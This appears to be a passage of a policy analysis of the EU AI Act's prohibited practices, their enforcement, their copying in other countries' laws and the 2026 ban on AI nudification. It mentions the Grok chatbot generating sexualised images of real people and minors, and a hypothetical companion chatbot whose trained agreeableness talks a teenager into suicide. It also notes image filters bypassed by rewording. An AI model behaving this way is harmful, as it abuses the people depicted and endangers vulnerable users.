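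Welfare agencies come closer to the banned practice. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from different agencies and flag people for possible fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that the law behind it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, and one of its risk models used nationality as an indicator. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. The Commission's guidelines describe a nearly identical system as an example of banned social scoring. The guidelines also note that Poland abandoned a system for profiling unemployed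 people after its constitutional court ruled against it.

Denmark offers the best test of relabelling because a system in use there overlaps with the ban. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays most Danish benefits, used dozens of models to pick claimants for fraud checks, based on data such as their foreign ties and living arrangements. Amnesty thought this was probably social scoring under the AI Act, but the authority disagreed. Its denial suggests that the term carries some stigma, since the authority evidently did not want it applied to its work. The denial does not prove evasion, because the authority had not renamed anything and a fraud check based on relevant data is lawful. No court has settled the dispute.

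France's family benefits fund has for years scored households to decide whom to check. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the country's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. They complained that the score rises for people who are poor, unemployed or disabled. They relied on data protection and discrimination law, although the AI Act had already been adopted.

Data protection law also applies as soon as somebody uses personal data to train a model, whereas the AI Act, including Article 5, excludes research and development before a system goes into service. *Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI trained on 3,000 student aid* (Rijo, 2026) describes a plan to train an AI screening tool on about 3,000 applications for a student disability supplement. The Danish data protection authority said in June 2024 that the applicants had to be told by post or digital mail, and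 that a notice on a website would not be enough. The same duty would apply to a fraud score, though this tool was not one.

Emotion recognition has a similar history. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls. The decision went further in one respect than Article 5 of the AI Act, whose ban on emotion recognition does not protect customers.

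The selection problem is acute here because the EU banned forms of scoring that its courts and regulators were already stopping. Their absence today would be little evidence that the ban worked. Article 5 does add some things to existing law. It covers sellers as well as users, and its maximum fine is 7 percent of turnover, compared with 4 percent under the GDPR. It also doesn't require proof of discrimination against a protected group, which would help a claimant whose score a model had lowered because of her internet connection.

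Those additions matter more because other duties in the Act have been delayed. A credit score or benefits model that falls outside the ban will usually count as "high-risk", which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Under the amended timetable, those duties start only on 2 December 2027. Until then, an organisation whose system falls just outside Article 5 faces few other demands under the AI Act and is constrained mainly by data protection law.

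### Enforcement so far

Denmark's enforcement has gone furthest of any made public. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's announcement *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (September 2026) reports that the agency has completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries.

Telemarketing was a sensible place to start because a sales call could involve manipulation, pressure on an elderly or indebted customer, and software that detects the seller's mood from their voice, all of which fall under the agency's remit. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* makes it responsible for the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition, while the data protection authority handles crime prediction and biometric sorting. The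 Danish bill published by Retsinformation, the state's legal database, provides for inspection visits, on-the-spot technical tests of AI systems, and help from outside experts and, if necessary, the police. Authorities may also publish their decisions.

An inspection can end in an order, a fine or nothing at all, so the announcement is evidence that Denmark is checking, but it doesn't show that telemarketers had been breaking the law. Enforcement has gaps even in Denmark, which in August still had no national supervisor or complaint route, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). This apparently applied to the newer rules that took effect that month, such as the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

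No fine under Article 5 is publicly known as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the bans are being obeyed or that authorities are neglecting to enforce them, because most authorities have had full powers for only four months and GDPR cases often took years.

The market for emotion recognition gives some reason to doubt that everyone complied. In April, fourteen months after the ban began, Scott (2026) complained in *EU AI Act Shock* that suppliers were still selling "agent wellbeing" dashboards that read call-centre workers' emotional state from their voices. This is a trade journalist's opinion piece, not a survey. In September, Fisher (2026) was still warning companies in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* that tools for scoring an agent's tone or flagging stress might be illegal. Suppliers could use words like "wellbeing" and "tone" to relabel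 emotion recognition, but they also used such words before the ban, so the names alone don't prove that they did.

The best-known product withdrawals happened too early to have been caused by the ban. HireVue, an American company that sells software for job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. Microsoft said in June 2022 that it would retire the emotion-inference feature of its face-analysis service. Critics had attacked both products as unscientific. The EU may have written into law a judgement that some of the more cautious companies had already reached. If so, the better test of the ban is whether it changes what less cautious companies do.

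Article 5 is stronger as a means of coordination. A software company faces one list in 27 countries, and if national authorities disagree about a product sold across borders, the Commission can decide whether it is prohibited. Unlike parties to a voluntary declaration, member states don't have to trust each other's promises. Ireland and Denmark are partial exceptions, since older treaty arrangements let them stay out of some of the rules on policing.

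### The exclusion for national security

The bans do not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, not the organisation, so it covers a private contractor that runs live face recognition for an intelligence agency but not a police force that uses it to look for burglars. A company that sells the same product for both policing and national security has to comply.

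The word "exclusively" makes relabelling harder, because a city cannot turn a welfare score into a security matter by moving it to another department. The Court of Justice has held that a state does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But governments define their own essential security interests, and outsiders rarely see what an intelligence service does with its software.

The exclusion also makes Article 5 a poor signal to rival powers, because a member state could comply fully while its intelligence service scored foreigners on their politics and its army used emotion recognition in interrogations.

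## How the bans spread into national law outside the EU

Article 5 of the AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell an AI system in the EU, or whose system produces results that people use there. It does not apply to foreign governments, but several have written similar lists. Texas, Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed AI laws in 2025, and Brazil's Congress is working on a bill from 2023. All four included a ban on social scoring in at least one draft. Vietnam dropped its ban before the law passed. The other three bans differ enough that the same scoring scheme could be legal in Brazil and illegal in Kazakhstan.

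This section compares the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (the Responsible AI Governance Act), Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), translated by the Vietnamese government's news portal, VGP. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian civil society groups, reproduces the Brazilian bill's list of prohibited uses in its paper *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025).

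| | Who is bound | What is banned | Main exceptions | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Texas** (in force since 1 January 2026) | Government bodies for scoring and biometrics, everyone for manipulation | Social scoring; inciting self-harm, violence or crime; some biometric identification | Public universities and hospital districts | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation and up to $40,000 a day, after 60 days to fix it |
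| **Kazakhstan** (in force since January 2026) | Anyone who creates or operates a system | Social scoring; harmful manipulation; biometric sorting for discrimination; reading emotions without consent | Scoring and emotion reading wherever another law allows them | Left to other laws |
| **Vietnam** (in force since 1 March 2026) | Developers, providers and users | Deception causing serious harm; exploiting vulnerable people | Systems solely for defence, security or ciphers | Draft law: fines up to 2 billion dong, about $76,000 |
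| **Brazil** (bill, not yet law) | Public bodies for scoring, everyone for the rest | Universal social scores; harmful manipulation; live biometric identification; crime prediction; autonomous weapons | Four for live identification, including arrest warrants | Fines up to 50 million reais, about $9 million |

### The social scoring clause in three versions

The EU's ban on social scoring includes the phrase "over a certain period of time". A drafter starting from scratch would have little reason to include it, so its presence in another text suggests copying from the EU. The phrase appears word for word in the Texas bill as first introduced and in Kazakhstan's law.

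The enacted Texas text no longer requires scoring to take place over a period of time, which arguably makes it broader than the EU's, since a one-off score can count. It keeps the EU's tests of unrelated context and disproportionate treatment, and adds a third, treatment that infringes a constitutional or legal right. But it covers only government bodies, and only if they act "with the intent to calculate or assign a social score". The agency must intend to produce the score, but need not intend to harm anyone with it. An agency that deliberately ranks residents by trustworthiness would therefore struggle to deny intent, though one that bought a "fraud model" could deny it more easily.

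Kazakhstan's law keeps the EU's description of social scoring but omits both of the EU's tests for when scoring is prohibited. It forbids assessing and classifying people on their behaviour or traits even if this harms no one. Read literally, the ban covers a bank's credit score and possibly a school report. But the law allows exceptions "provided for by the laws of the Republic of Kazakhstan", so an ordinary law can authorise a score. A claimant there therefore cannot argue in court, as she could in the EU, that a score her government approves of is disproportionate.

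Brazil's social scoring clause applies to public bodies that use a "universal" score to rank people for access to goods, services and public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way. It is narrower than the EU's ban, perhaps because it follows an earlier version of that ban. The law firm BMA found that the clause was already limited to public bodies when the bill was first presented. Jurists appointed by the Senate wrote that text in 2022, when the European Commission's proposal also covered only public authorities. The EU later extended its ban to companies, but Brazil did not.

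| Part of the EU clause | Texas | Kazakhstan | Brazil's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers private companies | No | Yes | No |
| "Over a certain period of time" | First version only | Yes | No |
| Known, inferred or predicted traits | Yes | Yes | No, only "attributes of personality" |
| Worse treatment in an unrelated context | Yes | No | No |
| Disproportionate treatment | Yes | No | Yes |
| New condition or exception | Intent to score | Any law may allow it | The score must be universal |

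The housing-benefit office discussed under Article 5, which scored claimants on unrelated data and stopped paying the highest scorers, would be treated differently under these laws. Its practice would probably be illegal in Texas. It would also be illegal in Kazakhstan, though parliament could permit it by adding a clause to the welfare code. In Brazil the office could argue that a score for one benefit is not universal, and Vietnam's list does not mention scoring. If a private landlord did the same thing to tenants, only the EU's and Kazakhstan's bans could apply.

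### Manipulation and biometric surveillance

The EU's ban on manipulation applies whether distorting people's behaviour is a system's objective or only its effect. Texas dropped the reference to effects, so a developer there breaks the law only if it "intentionally aims" to incite someone to self-harm, violence or crime. The Texas ban would not cover a companion chatbot that talks a teenager into suicide because its maker trained it to be agreeable, even though the harm is as bad as any the list is meant to prevent.

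Brazil's bill has the same weakness, and its wording is more confusing. One entry bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities with a harmful "objective or effect", but the introductory wording limits the ban to systems made "with the purpose of" doing so. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants that phrase deleted because intent is hard to prove. It points out that the bill would permit a tool that generates child sexual abuse material as long as nobody built it for that purpose.

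The Texas ban on biometric surveillance prohibits almost nothing. It bars government bodies from using AI to identify a specific person without consent, either from biometric data or by gathering images from the internet, but only if the gathering "would infringe on any right" the person already has. The definition of biometric data also excludes data generated from photographs and video, which face recognition usually relies on. The ban therefore has roughly zero depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense of the term. The Act may even weaken protection, because it overrides all local rules on the use of AI, so a Texas city could no longer pass an ordinance forbidding its police to use face recognition.

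Brazil's bill would forbid live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions that include catching people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison, recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants. Brazilian police already use this technology in large part to find wanted people, so Coalizão Direitos na Rede argues that the exceptions would legalise many current uses. It also cites cases in which police detained the wrong person after a false match. Kazakhstan's list does not mention live identification.

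Kazakhstan forbids using AI to read a person's emotions without consent in any setting, while the EU's ban covers only workplaces and schools. Kazakhstan's ban is probably weaker at work, where it matters most, because an employer can put the consent form in the employment contract.

Read literally, Kazakhstan's list also limits capabilities, because it prohibits the creation of systems "possessing one of the following functional capabilities". Almost any large language model can classify people by their behaviour if asked, so the literal reading would outlaw most chatbots. Officials presumably do not intend this. The wording looks like a use ban rewritten in engineering terms, and it leaves a company unsure what it has to remove.

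### How Vietnam's list shrank

In September 2025 Vietnam's science ministry published a draft AI law that followed the EU list more closely than the texts from Texas, Kazakhstan or Brazil did. DFDL's *Vietnam*, a law firm's summary, mentions bans on social scoring, live biometric identification by police and building face databases by indiscriminate scraping. Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* adds emotion recognition in workplaces and education. According to Apolat Legal's *Classification of artificial intelligence systems under the Draft Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026), the social scoring ban covered "state agencies, organizations, or businesses" and kept the EU's test of unrelated social contexts.

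Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks* reports that the minister still presented a class of banned "unacceptable-risk" systems on 17 November. The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December without that class or any of the entries on scoring, face recognition or emotions. It kept the bans on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerable people, and on fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order. The ban on fake content has no counterpart in the EU's original list. The law also forbids disabling the human oversight it requires.

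The provisions removed from Vietnam's draft and those kept suggest that the state's own interests influenced the cuts more than concern about foreign investors did, though this is an inference from the texts. *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control* (Yoo and Dinh, 2025) reported experts' warnings that the draft's sweeping provisions and penalties could deter investors. But a ban on live face recognition by police affects investors very little, while it considerably restricts a security ministry.

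*Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the result "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", meaning the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. That description fits the law's risk classes and general structure. The bans are better evidence of the opposite, because the government copied the EU's list, considered it for ten weeks and then removed most of it.

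### Legislating without a list

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. It puts duties on "high-impact" systems, such as those used in medicine or lending. It contains no list of prohibited uses, although civil society groups had asked for one. Fines reach 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 has neither bans nor fines. The Japanese government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, which are expected to cooperate.

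South Korea and Japan did not copy the EU's list of prohibited AI uses, although both are rich democracies that trade heavily with the EU and knew its text well. Their decision counts against the idea that European rules spread simply because the EU adopts them. A Korean or Japanese agency that scored citizens would still be subject to its country's constitution, privacy statutes and courts.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, worded its Framework Convention on AI to suit countries with and without lists of prohibited uses. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or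 the rule of law, but the convention doesn't name any such uses. In 2021, an expert committee doing preparatory work had said that particular attention was needed for social scoring used to determine access to essential services and for biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance.

A government can therefore comply by considering a ban and deciding against it. The obligation is binding, unlike UNESCO's sentence on social scoring, but it requires much less. The United States signed in 2024 and Japan in 2025, and it is hard to imagine either accepting a treaty that contained Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Parties must report on how they carry out the convention, so a critic could at least ask to see a government's assessment of whether a ban was needed.

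### Four routes out of Brussels

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012. In its pure form, companies follow EU rules worldwide without foreign governments passing any laws. A company must meet the rules to sell in Europe, and it applies them everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. It may then ask its own government to impose the same rules on its competitors.

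The Brussels effect explains the spread of EU rules on chemicals and car parts better than the spread of Article 5's bans. Software can behave differently in different countries, so a call-centre supplier can switch off emotion recognition for customers in Dublin and leave it on for customers in Dallas. Public agencies are the most likely to use social scoring, and they don't export anything. In a 2022 forecast based on market conditions, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the Commission's draft AI rules to have a Brussels effect, particularly where large American companies sell high-risk products.

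Drafters also borrow because a finished text saves time and work. Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"* states that the AI Act "in part, served as a foundation" for the Kazakh draft. This kind of borrowing explains why a country can adopt a clause without the regulators, guidelines and case law that give it meaning in the EU.

Accession is the most dependable route. Countries that want to join the EU, such as Moldova, Montenegro and Ukraine, must eventually adopt its laws, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt single-market legislation by treaty. Ordinary trade ties are a weaker route. Under its privacy law, the EU can let personal data flow freely to countries whose protections match its own, a status Japan obtained in 2019 and South Korea in 2021. The AI Act offers no comparable benefit to countries that copy the bans in Article 5.

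Domestic politics determines what happens to a ban after a country's legislators take it up. In Texas, a bill of December 2024 would have applied the social scoring ban to companies and banned emotion recognition. Business groups objected, and three months later its sponsor replaced it with a narrower bill that banned social scoring only by government. A limit on government was easier to pass in a conservative state where politicians had long attacked Chinese "social credit". In Brazil, an amendment described in a Senate report would have deleted the ban on live identification. It failed, but the exceptions to the ban achieve part of what the amendment's supporters wanted.

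### Telling influence from parallel invention

Two legislatures can independently ban the same thing because they face the same problem. Texas has regulated the commercial capture of fingerprints and face geometry since 2009, long before the AI Act, so European influence isn't needed to explain its interest in biometrics. Its clause on inciting self-harm also seems more like a response to American chatbot cases than an adaptation of Article 5.

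Shared details that a law on the problem would not need, such as the phrase about a period of time or the test of unrelated contexts, are better evidence of influence. Dates also help, because a copied clause should match the version of the European text that existed when it was drafted, as Brazil's does. A statement from the drafters is stronger evidence still. By these standards, European influence on the social scoring clauses is close to certain in Texas, Kazakhstan and Vietnam's draft, and very likely in Brazil. It is much less certain for the rest of their lists.

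There is little statistical research on the spread of AI bans because so few countries have adopted any. Schwab and colleagues compared the rules in twenty jurisdictions, but only at one point in time, so their comparison cannot show which countries copied others. Better studies exist for older fields such as competition law. In 2019, Bradford and three colleagues coded competition statutes from around the world and found that more countries had followed the EU's model than the American one. They attributed this partly to EU trade agreements and partly to a template that is easy to copy. Both factors could also help a short list of bans spread, although trade agreements rarely mention AI prohibitions.

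Privacy law provides the most encouraging figures on how laws spread, but these laws have spread much further than the conduct they were meant to produce. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar who has counted them for years, found privacy laws in 172 countries by early 2025. Many follow European models, and some are in countries whose regulators barely function. Jens Frankenreiter compared the privacy policies of hundreds of American online services before and after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, and found that many services gave the new rights only to Europeans.

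### Whether a copied ban changes conduct

No agency or company is known to have dropped a system because of the lists in Texas, Kazakhstan or Vietnam. All three laws are less than a year old, and Vietnam gives most existing systems until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026). The lack of cases therefore proves little, and for now, who can bring a case is better evidence of the bans' likely effect.

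Kazakhstan's penalties cover little of what its AI law prohibits. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes two new offences, failing to disclose AI-generated content and causing harm through the use of AI. Running a prohibited scoring system does not seem to be an offence in itself, so someone would have to show that it caused harm before its owner could be fined. Audits must check for prohibited capabilities, but the law requires them only for owners who apply to join an official list of trusted systems, so a ministry with a dubious system can avoid an audit by not applying.

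Texas has strong institutions but still has an enforcement problem. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The attorney general has been effective against companies, winning a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta in 2024 under the older biometric law. But the social scoring ban applies to government bodies, and the attorney general's office normally defends state agencies in court. An agency also gets 60 days to correct a violation before any lawsuit, so it could score people for years and avoid being sued by stopping once it was notified.

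A rule borrowed from another jurisdiction can still constrain a government if a court is willing to enforce it. Kenya modelled its 2019 data protection law on the EU's, and in 2021 its High Court used that law to halt the rollout of a national digital identity card because the government had not first assessed the privacy risks. The case had an independent court, a litigant with standing and a statute that imposed a definite duty. Kazakhstan's scoring ban imposes no such duty, because another law can always remove it.

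### EU delays and American opposition

The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI but not its bans, so the delay gives other governments no excuse to drop their own lists. It may still have made the AI Act as a whole look less convincing as a model. Any effect on Vietnam is hard to see, because the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, only three weeks before the Vietnamese vote, and the proposal did not change the prohibitions on scoring and face recognition.

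American pressure is more direct. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1. The Texas governor had signed the state's Act nine days before that vote. In his signing statement, he instructed agencies to protect federal funding if federal law later prohibits state enforcement. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The threat of federal action did not stop Texas from passing its Act, but it gives officials there a reason to be cautious about enforcing it.

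Outside pressure could most easily have mattered in Brazil, but domestic reasons explain most of the delay in passing its AI bill. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, the following March (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In June 2026 the Chamber's president put off a vote until the two houses agreed on a text (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), which also reported that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had set AI regulation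 aside when they met in late September, while Brazil's Congress kept debating it.

Brazil's AI bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies in early November. One of its most disputed provisions would require AI developers to pay rights holders and is unrelated to the bans. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) examines this issue for news publishers. When bans are part of a larger AI law, they cannot pass until legislators settle the rest of it.

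## The EU's 2026 ban on AI nudification: adding a use to the list

Nudification software turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image of them. The AI Act's original eight bans did not cover it. In 2026 the EU banned it, along with AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These are the first additions to Article 5, so they give a rough measure of how far a list of prohibited uses can fall behind and how long it takes to update.

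| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | DeepNude, an early nudification app, goes on sale |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act without a ban on nudification |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force, still without one |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the "Digital Omnibus", a bill to simplify and delay parts of the Act |
| Around New Year 2026 | Users of X generate sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok |
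| 7 May 2026 | EU negotiators agree on the Omnibus, including the new bans |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans start to apply |

The bans took effect almost seven and a half years after DeepNude, 28 months after the AI Act entered into force and about eleven months after the Grok scandal. Which period counts as the delay depends on what caused the delay.

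### New technique, scale or politics

Nudification tools were already in use when the EU was drafting the 2024 Act, so their omission from the list was an oversight or a choice. The DeepNude app came out almost two years before the Commission proposed the Act. Its developer withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but copies kept circulating. By mid-2020, according to the security firm Sensity, users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. In September 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nudes of about twenty local girls, while Spain was leading the negotiations on the Act for EU governments.

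Changes in technique did affect what a ban had to cover. DeepNude only undressed people in photos, whereas by 2025 a general image model could do this as one of thousands of possible edits. A ban written in 2021 for apps made to undress people would not have covered Grok.

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which bought the social network X in 2025. Users could ask it to alter photos of real people, even ordinary ones posted online, as Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample. Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported that Grok was still producing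 sexualised images of prominent women and minors on 7 January.

Lawmakers explain the addition mainly by scale. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the "widespread use" of nudification systems since the EU adopted the AI Act. Use did grow, and Grok made nudification available to X's huge audience, but the Telegram and Almendralejo cases had already shown in 2023 that the problem was not marginal.

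Politics explains more of the delay. In 2024 the EU had partial substitutes for a ban. A directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to create and publish sexual deepfakes, and the AI Act requires labels on deepfakes. Neither measure stops anyone from selling nudification tools, and a label does little to help a woman whose colleagues have seen the picture. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called transparency and later removal "not nearly enough" in the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

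The Grok scandal also broke while a suitable bill, the Omnibus, was under negotiation. The bill had to pass before 2 August 2026, when duties for high-risk AI would otherwise have started. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament and one of its two lead negotiators on the bill, led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The ban probably also made the bill easier to support for members who disliked relaxing the AI Act. Parliament voted on the package as a whole, approving it by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, so the result does not show how many members supported the ban itself.

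The scandal therefore changed the politics, and the Omnibus made a quick response possible. Negotiators agreed on the new bans in only about four months, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Banning a harmful use could take much longer if it comes to public attention when no bill like the Omnibus is available.

### The Commission's first review of the list

The AI Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether Article 5 needs changing. The Commission sent its first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), to Parliament and the Council on 20 May 2026, thirteen days after negotiators had agreed on the new bans. The report's evidence dates from before the Grok scandal.

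The Commission first asked member states whether the list should change. At a meeting in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change it, and nine sent written statements to the same effect. They argued that the bans had applied for only three months, enforcement had not begun, and nobody had enough experience to judge them. This is a sensible reason to wait before judging the existing bans, but not to put off looking for gaps, because regulators will never gain enforcement experience with a use that is not on the list.

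A public consultation that summer drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10 percent of respondents proposed additional bans. This is weak evidence that the rest were satisfied with the list, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. The consultation was also mainly about high-risk AI, and the respondents included 150 companies and 93 associations but only 56 civil society groups.

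The Commission's third source was a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The database uses AI to collect cases, largely from news reports, and contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. The Commission picked out around 30 percent of the total for closer study. About two thirds of those, or roughly 750 incidents, either fell under Article 5 or seemed serious enough to consider for it.

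Some of these were already illegal, such as emotion recognition at work. But a "considerable number" involved harmful practices that Article 5 did not clearly cover, and the Commission identified sexual deepfakes as one of the main groups. It gave no exact figure because the database contains only brief summaries. The data also undercount private abuse, since a fake nude circulating in one school rarely makes the news.

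The review identified a "potential regulatory gap" for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, which the Commission would analyse further. Negotiators had by then agreed on the wording of the ban that would fill this gap, so the review is very unlikely to have prompted it, although the Commission may have shared its findings informally earlier.

The review also shows which uses might be banned next. One member state suggested banning AI made to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws probably covered it. Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration control, which the Act treats only as high-risk. The Commission is also monitoring addictive design, scams, and chatbots that act as companions or therapists.

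### Why the manipulation bans did not cover it

Two of the original bans, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, seem like they might apply, because a fake nude is deceptive and the victims are often young.

Both bans, however, concern systems that distort someone's behaviour. A nudification app does not get the woman in the photograph to do anything, and she may not know the picture exists. It does not manipulate the user either, because it gives him the picture he asked for. The Commission therefore concluded that neither ban applied, since these systems do not manipulate children or other victims into harmful behaviour.

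The Commission thinks the existing bans may cover an AI system used in a scam if the financial harm is significant and the AI plausibly caused it. For example, if a criminal clones a man's voice, phones his mother and persuades her to transfer €20,000, the system has deceived her into a decision that harms her. Software that undresses a photograph may be equally harmful, but it does not change what its victim does.

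### Who can change the list

The Commission cannot add anything to Article 5 by itself. It has to propose a law, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have to negotiate and adopt it.

The Act's list of high-risk uses is easier to change. The Commission can add a use by delegated act, a legal measure that it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. The new use must belong to one of eight areas already in the Act, such as employment or policing, and must be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Parliament or the Council can block the delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose a high risk.

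When lawmakers revised the Commission's delegated powers in the Omnibus, they did not add a power to amend Article 5. They must therefore still use the slow legislative procedure to change the list of prohibited uses, as they did this time.

A faster procedure could have brought the ban in sooner. The Commission's incident data ended in May 2025. If the Commission had been able to adopt a delegated act that September, and nobody had objected, a ban could have taken effect in December, just as people started using Grok to undress strangers. Such a procedure would also make additions to the list less dependent on whether a suitable bill happens to be before Parliament.

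However, the formal procedure was only one cause of the delay, and possibly not the main one. The Commission did not seem to be in a hurry. A year after its data ended, it still called the gap "potential". Most member states saw no need for change, so they might also have objected to a delegated act.

Adding a ban by delegated act is also open to a constitutional objection, because the EU treaties let such acts change only "non-essential elements" of a law. A new ban with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover is hard to describe as non-essential. Bans on generating images also restrict freedom of expression, which is a good reason to have elected politicians debate them. The 2026 clauses draw distinctions about consent, medical images and realism that needed that kind of debate and may have benefited from it.

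The EU has made a partial exception for drugs. Since 2017 the Commission has had the power to add new psychoactive substances to the EU's legal definition of a drug by delegated act, after a scientific risk assessment. A similar power for AI might survive a court challenge if lawmakers set equally definite criteria. The standard that the Commission now applies to Article 5, that a practice must be "particularly harmful and abusive", is much vaguer than the criteria for drugs. A compromise would be a temporary ban that lapses after a year unless Parliament and the Council turn it into law.

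### What the new clauses forbid

One new clause covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including entirely synthetic material. This second clause allows for defences in national law, for instance for police investigations or tests of a model's safeguards.

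The rules differ for providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use one. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

- Generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

A deployer violates the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so someone who gets a nude image by accident has not violated it.

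The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore doesn't cover a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo, although doing so may be a crime under national law. This means the ban relies mainly on the rule for providers. Britain created criminal offences covering the tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) explains these offences to police.

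The ban on sexual deepfakes of adults defines nudity narrowly and, according to its preamble, does not cover partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden. Many of the most notorious requests to Grok were to put a woman in a bikini, and a tool that does only this would remain lawful under the ban. Sexual stories about a real person also seem to fall outside it, because the clause covers images, audio and "similar material". A company could switch from the banned practice to one of these uses and still have mostly the same customers and victims.

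Renaming a nudification app would not exempt it from the ban. An app called a "virtual fitting room" is still illegal if users can readily get nudes of real people from it and it lacks safeguards.

### A general-purpose image model under the ban

Suppose a company sells a model that edits photographs from written instructions. Its customers mostly use it to change backgrounds and make advertisements, and the company never mentions nudity. The table compares versions of this product with a dedicated nudification app.

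| Product | Can the provider sell it in the EU? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| App advertised for undressing people in photos without their consent | No | This is its intended purpose |
| General editor that makes nudes of real people on request, with no filter | No | The result is foreseeable and repeatable, and nothing prevents it |
| The same editor with strong filters and a team that fixes reported loopholes | Yes | Its safeguards are probably adequate |
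| The same filters, but a well-known rewording has defeated them for months | Probably not | The provider has not corrected reported misuse |
| Downloadable model that makes nudes only after someone retrains it extensively | Probably | The retraining is a significant technical modification |
| Downloadable model with a filter that users can switch off by deleting a line of code | Unclear | Deleting a line hardly seems significant, but the rules allow for how a model is distributed |

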